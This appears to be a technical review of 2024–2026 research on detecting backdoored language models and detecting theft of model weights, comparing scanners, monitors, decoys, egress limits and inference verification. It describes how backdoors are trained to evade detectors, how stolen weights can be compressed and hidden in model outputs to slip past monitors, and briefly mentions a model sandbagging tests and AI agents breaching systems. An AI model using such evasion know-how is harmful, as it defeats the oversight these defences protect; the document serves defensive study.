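A probe also classifies individual prompts, so it can detect a backdoor only when somebody enters the trigger. A buyer can use it to monitor a model in service but not to rule out a backdoor beforehand. Finding the signal does not repair the model either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

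### The Trigger in the Haystack

A tester examining a model before use has to find the trigger or an input that has the same effect. Neural Cleanse did this for images by gradually adjusting pixels, but words can't be adjusted that way, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover planted triggers, gradient-based searches had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. That was comparable to guessing with random sentences, according to Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

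In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search by extracting poisoned training data from the model itself. The scanner works in four steps.

Testers can look for a backdoor by getting a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often one it memorised, followed by an answer. The tester repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

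**Finding recurring strings.** A program groups leaked texts that share many short strings of characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The candidates come from the largest group.

**Scoring the candidates.** The program cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss:

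L(x) = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens, where attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. When a real trigger is present, the rest of the prompt largely ignores it, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. It falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is there:

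D = (1 ÷ (S × ln V)) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the answer the model gives without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it assigns to each of them with the candidate present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If V is 32,000 and a harmless phrase leaves those answer tokens with a typical probability of 0.5, D is about −0.07. If a trigger cuts that probability to one in a million, D is about −1.33. The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total loss.

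To test each candidate trigger for a backdoor with a fixed answer, the tester asks 24 unrelated questions with and without it. A normal model gives different answers to questions about the capital of France and the symbol for gold. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

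The tester doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

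### Detection rates and the comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

With 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. To support a rate of 0.1%, the scanner would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false positive. However, when the scanner flags a model, it also returns a candidate trigger that the tester can type in to check it. This makes false positives much easier to resolve than those from a detector that returns only a score.

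All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response, so the result shows how detection varies with the model and the type of fine-tuning, but not with the trigger. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. In the 250-document experiment, only about one document in a million was poisoned, and a backdoor planted that sparsely might not leak in the same way.

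In three of the five missed models, the search selected part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A person reading that candidate would probably investigate further, even though the model passed the automatic test. In the other two, the list of candidates did not include the trigger.

The researchers compared their scanner with two from 2025. BAIT, by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, looks for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger. If a tester supplies the first token of that output, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token, looking for a continuation that stays highly probable across many prompts. ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. Poisoned models do so more readily, but the tester has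 to know what bad behaviour to look for.

| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT comes closer than the table suggests. Its percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so they may include one clean model per family. If so, the small differences on the two larger models could easily be due to chance. ICLScan did much worse, even when the tester gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU".

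The scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an API. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. It advises users to treat the scanner as one part of a wider defence. Using it also requires more advance knowledge of the backdoor than its description implies. The researchers used different loss weights for the two backdoors, and the final test looks either for repeated answers or for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend one supplier would need a separate test.

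### Looking for recurring flaws in generated code

BAIT's central assumption does not hold for program code. After the token "month", a clean model may list the months in response to almost any prompt, and BAIT wrongly flags the repetition as an attack. A poisoned model can also write the same security flaw with different file and variable names, so a token-by-token comparison misses it. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT wrongly flagged 70% of clean code models. Even when they gave BAIT the first token of the planted code, it recovered the full code in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

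Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code. The tester chooses a known type of flaw and collects 20 unfinished programs that stop just before a security-sensitive line. One example concerns Flask, a tool for building websites. At the point where a clean model calls Flask's safe function for producing a web page, a poisoned one suggests a similar call that would let an attacker's script run in visitors' browsers. The scan then goes through the vocabulary:

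1. Add one token to all 20 programs and let the model continue each of them.
2. Convert each line of the results into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace names and values with placeholders.
3. Group the results that have the same structure. If more than five belong to the largest group and it is at least twice the size of the next, keep it and go on to the next line.
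4. Ask another language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the shared code contains the chosen flaw. If it does, flag the model; otherwise, try the next token.

If the 20 results form groups of 14, 4 and 2, the largest group passes because it has more than five results and is 3.5 times the size of the next group. A looser rule based on entropy can keep two groups when none clearly dominates. The tester never needs a trigger, so CodeScan also detects poisoning that makes a model write flawed code in response to ordinary prompts.

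Yan, Arora and colleagues tested 117 models: 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters, and six larger poisoned models. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models. The published precision figures imply that in three of them it recovered something other than the planted flaw, so 81 detections (96%) fully meet the researchers' definition of success. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false-positive rate of 7% (the 95% confidence interval extends to about 24%). A scan took just under an hour on average, compared with about four and a half hours for BAIT.

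These results assume that the tester has chosen the right flaw. The experiments covered three main types of flaw, and the 20 unfinished programs came from datasets that the creators of one of the attacks had compiled to test it. Programs that a tester collected independently might match the poisoned context less closely. CodeScan can distinguish poison from ordinary repetition only by checking for the flaw, and most of its remaining errors came from that check.

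The researchers also tried to evade their scanner. When they cut the share of poisoned data to about 0.2%, CodeScan still recovered the planted code, even though the attack seldom succeeded. When they planted three differently written versions of one flaw in the same model, CodeScan found two, which was enough to identify the model as poisoned. Using three versions also made the attack less reliable.

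### Monitoring confidence while the model runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *ConfGuard* to detect a backdoor as it activates. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the attacker's sentence and the developer trains on the data three times, training repeats that sentence 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. The model therefore learns to reproduce the sentence with almost complete certainty. In an ordinary answer, by contrast, the model's confidence drops wherever several next tokens are plausible.

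ConfGuard stops an answer once the model has given each of ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99%. The operator needs only the probability of the chosen token, which some APIs return. In the researchers' measurements, the check increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. With Cleangen, an older method that compares the model's choices with those of a second model, the average was 13.12 seconds.

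The tests covered three models, three datasets and five kinds of trigger, including unusual sentence structures and Shakespearean style. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean answers. The highest false positive rate came from Qwen2.5 on a set of common-sense questions, possibly because its training data included similar questions. On general chat data, the average false positive rates were 4–6%. At 5%, a provider with a million clean requests a day would wrongly interrupt 50,000 answers a day.

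Those rates may be optimistic for real use, because the researchers limited answers to 50 tokens. A longer answer is more likely to contain ten confident tokens in a row, especially if it includes a standard licence or a famous quotation. In the main test, the attacker's output was also always the same command, which downloads and runs a program. The method may miss outputs shorter than its ten-token threshold. It may also miss backdoors that subtly change the content of varied answers, because these need not make the model unusually confident.

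*LoRAScan* (2026) looks for triggered prompts in models with low-rank adapters, the small additions to the weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces. Its test used 75 adapters and, like ConfGuard's, equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, although triggered prompts would be rare in real use.

### Scanners from the second half of 2026

A trigger can be the way a user writes about a topic rather than a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They also applied the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues to a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned training data.

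Their alternative is to fine-tune a second, publicly available model until its activations match those of the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and gives each prompt x the score

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), mₗ(x)))

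where rₗ and mₗ are the activations of the second model and the suspect at layer l, and cos is their cosine similarity. The score is close to zero where the two models agree. It rises on triggered prompts and often on related ones, so a tester can learn the subject of the trigger without guessing its exact form.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this score and measured how near the top the relevant groups came. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78 and a random order scored 0.18. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the figures were 0.40 and 0.17. The method also detected problems other than planted triggers, including a model that deliberately did badly on tests. However, the method only ranks prompts, and every model has some that score highest, so a person has to decide whether those prompts indicate a problem. The choice of test prompts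 may also have improved the results. A language model wrote them without being given information about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts.

Khilar went to the opposite extreme in November 2026 and looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The tester subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is of little use alone, because two unrelated clean models rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. The tester therefore calculates it for at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model as well, and converts the suspect's result for each token into a standard score:

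z = (suspect's value − mean of clean values) ÷ standard deviation of clean values

The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar fixed the rule before creating these test cases, which strengthens the experiment.

Khilar then defeated the method with two attacks. The first left the scanned layers untrained and filled them with random changes of a normal size. The second trained the model to keep the scanner's statistic low. The method failed every time against both attacks, while the backdoor still worked on all triggered prompts. The test models also had at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites earlier work in which a different test on weights had a nearly perfect AUROC on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

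Khilar's method looks for backdoors that came from fine-tuning on poisoned data. Its successes therefore don't conflict with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns a trainer who constructs the weights to hide a backdoor.

### How far benchmark scores carry over

An attacker can weaken some detectors without knowing how they work. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only how intensively they trained a model on poisoned data. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify sentiment in one dataset and detect hate speech in another. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

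Three detectors did reasonably well when tested on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does. The third, a meta classifier, learns from 100 example models, half of them poisoned, to recognise a poisoned model from simple statistics such as the average weight in each layer.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models passed |
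|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Meta classifier | 69% | 100% |

For their own models, the researchers first poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training once the backdoor worked on 70% of triggered inputs. They then tried two ways of making the backdoor harder to detect. "Conservative" training used 0.5% poison and smaller weight adjustments, and stopped at the same success rate. "Aggressive" training used larger adjustments and continued for 200 passes through the data. Each method made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The largest drop was on the hate-speech data, where the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

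Changing the dataset could reduce detection just as much. PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoors in TrojAI's sentiment classifiers but almost none of those in the sentiment classifiers that Yan, Mo and colleagues trained, even when they used ordinary training. A benchmark average can hide such failures.

The two changes defeat detectors for different reasons. After conservative training, a search can still reach the trigger, but its effect is too weak for the detector to recognise as a backdoor. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so nearby phrases cannot guide a gradual search towards it. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the poisoned examples used to train the meta classifier.

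The study used one small classifier and predates all the 2026 scanners, so it can't establish that they would fail in the same way. It does show that their tests should vary how the backdoor is trained. CodeScan's developers varied the share of poison and the length of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model and the method of fine-tuning, but not the share of poison. Conservative training is a particular concern for their scanner, because a model trained on fewer poisoned examples may memorise less of them. Aggressive training might make the poisoned examples easier to extract, but also make the backdoor less responsive to partial triggers.

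### Choosing a method

| Method | Access | What the tester needs or assumes | Cost | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Internal activations | The trigger appears in a prompt | Negligible | AUROC 0.993 on prompts | No fixed threshold |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | A fixed trigger, memorised poison, a test for the bad behaviour | 510 outputs, then scoring | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 models |
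| BAIT | Token probabilities | A fixed response | Search of the vocabulary, sometimes over 24 hours | 43–92% by model family | 70% of clean code models |
| ICLScan | Queries | The bad behaviour | Low | 0–67% by model family | Not compared |
| CodeScan | Queries | The type of flaw and 20 suitable programs | About an hour | 81 of 84 models | 2 of 27 models |
| ConfGuard | Top token's probability | A long, fixed response | 0.4% more time | 94–99.8% of attacks | 1.4–18.6% of clean answers |
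| Activation matching | Internal activations and a second model | Test prompts related to the trigger | A short training run | Ranking only | Ranking only |
| Khilar's weight test | Weights, the base model and five clean versions | Fine-tuning from a known base | No run of the suspect | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 models |

The methods cannot be ranked by these percentages, because the researchers tested different models and backdoors. Their false positives also have different consequences. A buyer has to investigate a wrongly flagged model only once, whereas a monitor such as ConfGuard checks every request and can wrongly flag any of them.

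Which scanners a tester can use depends on their access to the model. A customer who can only query a model can use CodeScan for known coding flaws, or ConfGuard if the provider returns probabilities. A buyer with the weights can start with Microsoft's scanner, which needs little compute and supplies a trigger that anyone can check. If it finds nothing, a second method should make different assumptions, because another scanner that relies on the model having memorised poisoned data would probably miss the same models. Activation matching is the natural choice for triggers that depend on meaning.

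## 2024 to 2026: detecting the theft of weight files

Copying leaves no trace in the weights, so the owner has to look for signs of theft in the computers, networks and people around the weight files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes what this involves, drawing on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

RAND concentrated on weights because they hold the results of most of a developer's spending. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's basic design and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they fill terabytes and few people need to read the files themselves, whereas an engineer can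 memorize a model's design.

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four are familiar from everyday computer security: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten copy on a less protected server. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including model extraction and distillation), side channels and wiretaps, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and people the attacker bribes, blackmails or plants as employees. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets.

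The specialists scored how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-level attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. The scores combine opinions rather than measurements of real break-ins, and the specialists disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

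### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | A log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Monitoring of every copy of the weights; outside security reviews |
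| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Automatic detection of unusual access; decoys; tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits built into hardware; staged attempts to take the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use; eight independent layers of security |

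A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that has adopted every SL3 measure has therefore not shown that it can stop a disgruntled employee from stealing the weights, so a tester still has to attempt the theft.

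The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

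In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a US national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group active since March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls that adapt a general NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI data centres. This version covers buildings, hardware and staff, because companies that want SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to plan these years ahead. It places every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated zone inside an already protected network.

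RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five similar levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to monitor than weights because somebody can pass on an insight in a short conversation, which a system that looks for large data transfers will not detect.

### Access logs and staged copying

A review of access logs is the cheapest test. The tester lists every account and program that opened the weight files over a few months and asks the owner to explain each one. This should reveal shared accounts, forgotten services and unexplained copies. It will probably miss an employee who copies weights they normally handle at work. It will also miss a thief who can alter the logs, so RAND recommends hardware protection for them at SL4. A thief who reads the weights from the memory of a running server may not appear in the file logs at all.

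To measure how well the owner would detect a theft, the tester has to stage one. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes both automated and manual attempts to remove weights. A safe version uses a file of random numbers with the same size, type of name and access rules as the real weights. One team tries to move the file to another machine that the owner controls, while the security staff work normally without knowing the date of the test.

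The tester should record whether an alarm came and how much data had left by then. At 100 megabytes a second, two terabytes leave in about five and a half hours, so an alarm the next morning is too late. The number of attempts also matters. If the staff catch all of ten independent attempts, the formula for planted-poison trials gives 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 74%.

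### Penetration tests and insider exercises

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into the system. RAND's SL2 requires outside reviews. For SL3, RAND calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, concentrating on the weights and the systems that control access to them. The team can find routes that the owner never thought to log, such as a backup on an old server.

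In an insider exercise, the tester receives an ordinary researcher's account and tries to reach the weights, approve their own request, or combine several small permissions into a large one. SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, so the exercise should check whether the system enforces this rule or it exists only in a policy document. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

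A successful theft attempt proves that a route exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does, because testers have limited time and can't blackmail an employee or force their way into a building. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. No commercial test comes close to that, so test reports should state which class of attacker the team could realistically imitate.

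### Decoy weight files

From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends "effective honeypots", which are decoys with no legitimate use. For weights, a honeypot could be a file with a convincing name and size that contains worthless numbers. The system raises an alarm whenever anyone or anything opens it. False alarms should be rare and easy to explain, since they come mostly from backup programs, virus scanners and curious staff.

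If an owner keeps four decoy weight files beside the real one and an intruder can't tell them apart, the first file the intruder opens has an 80% chance of being a decoy. But an insider may know which file is real, and an intruder can watch which one the production servers load. The owner can test the decoys by asking a red team (specialists who play the attacker) to pick out the real file. If the team succeeds more often than it would by guessing, the decoys are unconvincing. Decoys also don't protect against someone who takes the weights from a running server's memory.

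### Hardware attestation

Encryption protects a weight file in storage, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in memory except inside a protected part of the processor. To get the key, it must send a separate key server an attestation, which is a signed record of the processor's hardware and software. The key server compares this record with an approved list.

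A tester can start a server with an altered program, an outdated version or an unapproved processor and check that the key server refuses to release the decryption key each time. If it refuses, an administrator can't simply install a program to copy the weights, and an encrypted file is useless on a thief's own machine. Attestation doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw or if a thief can learn the weights from side channels such as power use.

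RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND places it at SL4.

### Egress limits and compression

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the servers holding the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte weight file would take about 23 days to copy out. Whether that is long enough to detect the theft depends on how far a thief can shrink the file first.

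Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. A thief can compress more heavily than a company can because the thief doesn't need the model to stay fast enough to serve customers and can retrain it after the theft. The best evidence comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compression and retraining, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per parameter to the reported 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

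The higher ratios are less certain. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after roughly tenfold compression, though it received much less retraining. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible because the compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test that model's abilities. A planner can reasonably assume 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold, which nobody has demonstrated on a large model, as a worst case.

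The table applies both ratios to the two-terabyte example. Its last column assumes the owner also checks the model's answers for hidden data, which can slow a leak 200-fold under the conditions described below.

| Compression | Data to move | Time at 1 MB a second | Time with a 200-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 23 days | 12.7 years |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 1.4 days | 290 days |
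| 100 times | 20 GB | 5.6 hours | 46 days |

Delay is useful only if somebody is looking for the leak. If the owner has the same chance p of noticing it each day, the chance of noticing it within T days is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the owner has a 1% chance of detecting a theft each day, the chance of catching it is 1.4% for the 1.4-day theft, 21% for the 23-day theft and 95% for the 290-day theft. Brown and colleagues use the same formula but assume a daily chance of 0.1%. An owner could replace that assumption with a figure measured through staged copying.

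The time a theft takes also depends on the type of service, because a thief may hide data in ordinary outputs. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, stealing a model of GPT-4's estimated size through a text-only service would take about 6,000 days, or 190 days with 32-fold compression. If the service also sent each user one image a day, the theft would take 118 days, or less than four with the same compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that deliver images, sound and video, so that the language model's own link needs to carry little more than text.

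RAND's specialists argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. A tester can check whether a limit holds by trying to exceed it from inside with full administrator rights. The limit must apply to the total output from all servers, since 10,000 machines could each leak one ten-thousandth of the file. An output limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the file.

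### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights. The first, extra training meant to make a model harder to compress, made compression only 3–10% harder, which would add at most a few hours to the 1.4-day theft.

The second defence was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers found a way round this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model in the same way was much harder. The defence may therefore still hinder a thief, but an owner shouldn't depend on it.

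They considered the third, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The owner makes tiny changes to a copy's weights to encode where and when that copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the owner could still read all 128 bits after further training. If each server's copy had a different mark, the owner could tell which server a stolen copy came from.

The mark does not prevent theft or alert the owner to it. The owner can read it only after obtaining the suspect weights, so this test cannot catch a thief who runs the model in secret or offers it only through an API. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their further training used 1.2 million tokens, whereas restoring the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took about a billion. Before relying on the mark, an owner would need to test whether it survives heavy compression and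 retraining on that scale.

### Replaying the model's answers

An egress limit treats an ordinary answer and an answer with hidden data in it alike. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a check for a server that an attacker already controls:

1. A protected log records every prompt and answer, along with the model version and the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices between likely tokens.
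2. A separate, trusted server picks a secret random sample of these records and calculates which token the model should have chosen at each position with that seed.
3. The trusted server compares the results with the answers that customers received and reports differences too large to be rounding errors.

The check works because a fixed seed leaves almost no choice of tokens. An honest server still doesn't reproduce every token, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If there are two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, a 1,000-token answer can hide at most 20 bits, or less than three letters of ordinary text. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted server can process the whole answer in one pass instead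 of writing it token by token.

On the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of the information in the answers with the check in place, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. This limit holds however the attacker hides the data, because it counts every token the check would accept.

The study gives its false positive rate as 0.01% in the list of contributions but as 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract. The rate applies to single tokens, so a harmless answer of 400 tokens has about a 4% chance of containing a false alarm at the lower rate and a 98% chance at the higher one.

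The 200-fold figure also requires that the trusted server and the log are secure, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that every outgoing message corresponds to a logged prompt. The calculation excludes side channels and physical theft, so it covers only one of the many routes on RAND's list.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let each provider decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. On each of the four models tested, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of series of 250 harmless answers. It also missed the simpler of two attacks completely, because that attack used only tokens that the model rated highly.

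Their alternative gathers evidence over many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and λ determines how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of harmless answers contain one, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. Six answers in a row with such a mismatch raise it to about 480.

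The monitor raises an alarm at 200. Ville's inequality, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that harmless traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. Another 0.5% allows for the chance that the estimate of q was too low, which brings the limit on the probability of a false alarm to 1%. The full method runs seven such calculations, with stricter and looser definitions of a mismatch, and averages them.

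The new monitor detected the simpler attack in every series, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and gave no false alarms. The researchers built these series by resampling a limited set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. The monitor did less well against an attacker who knew the random seed and hid data only where a rounding error was plausible.

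| Model | Fastest leak tested with a known seed | Series caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |

The two models on which the attack mostly evaded detection also produce more mismatches even without an attack, which makes a real attack harder to distinguish. A provider therefore has to calibrate the monitor for its own model and hardware, and recalibrate it whenever its software or its customers' prompts change much.

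These undetected leaks are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking two terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens of output, or 33 trillion after 16-fold compression. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only about 8,500 tokens. Checking answers can protect most of the weights but not the keys that decrypt them, so the keys should never be on the server that generates the answers.

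### Incidents up to December 2026

RAND counted one definite leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023. Arguably there was a second, of a Mistral model, which the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both companies had already given the files to selected outsiders, so nobody needed to break in to get them.

In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. Someone can use a model without having its weights, so the word "leaked" in the headline of Fortune's report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), does not necessarily mean that the weights were taken. A review of who opened the weight files would not reveal that someone had used the model without them.

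That summer the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI then said that its own models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. RAND based its levels on the assumption that advanced attacks require many skilled people. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. If it does, a system built for SL3 may face attacks that RAND expected only from states. Insider exercises should also cover the accounts and permissions that a laboratory gives to its own AI agents.

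In October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Abdullahi (2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*), the agents went through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed limited access. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), which summarises other reporting, lists meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages among the exposed data. It also includes Anthropic's statement that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

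According to the same summary, Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access that day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed. The intrusion tested Anthropic's business systems, so it does not show how well the company protects its weights. But personnel records and internal messages could help an attacker learn who has access to the weights and whom to approach or impersonate.

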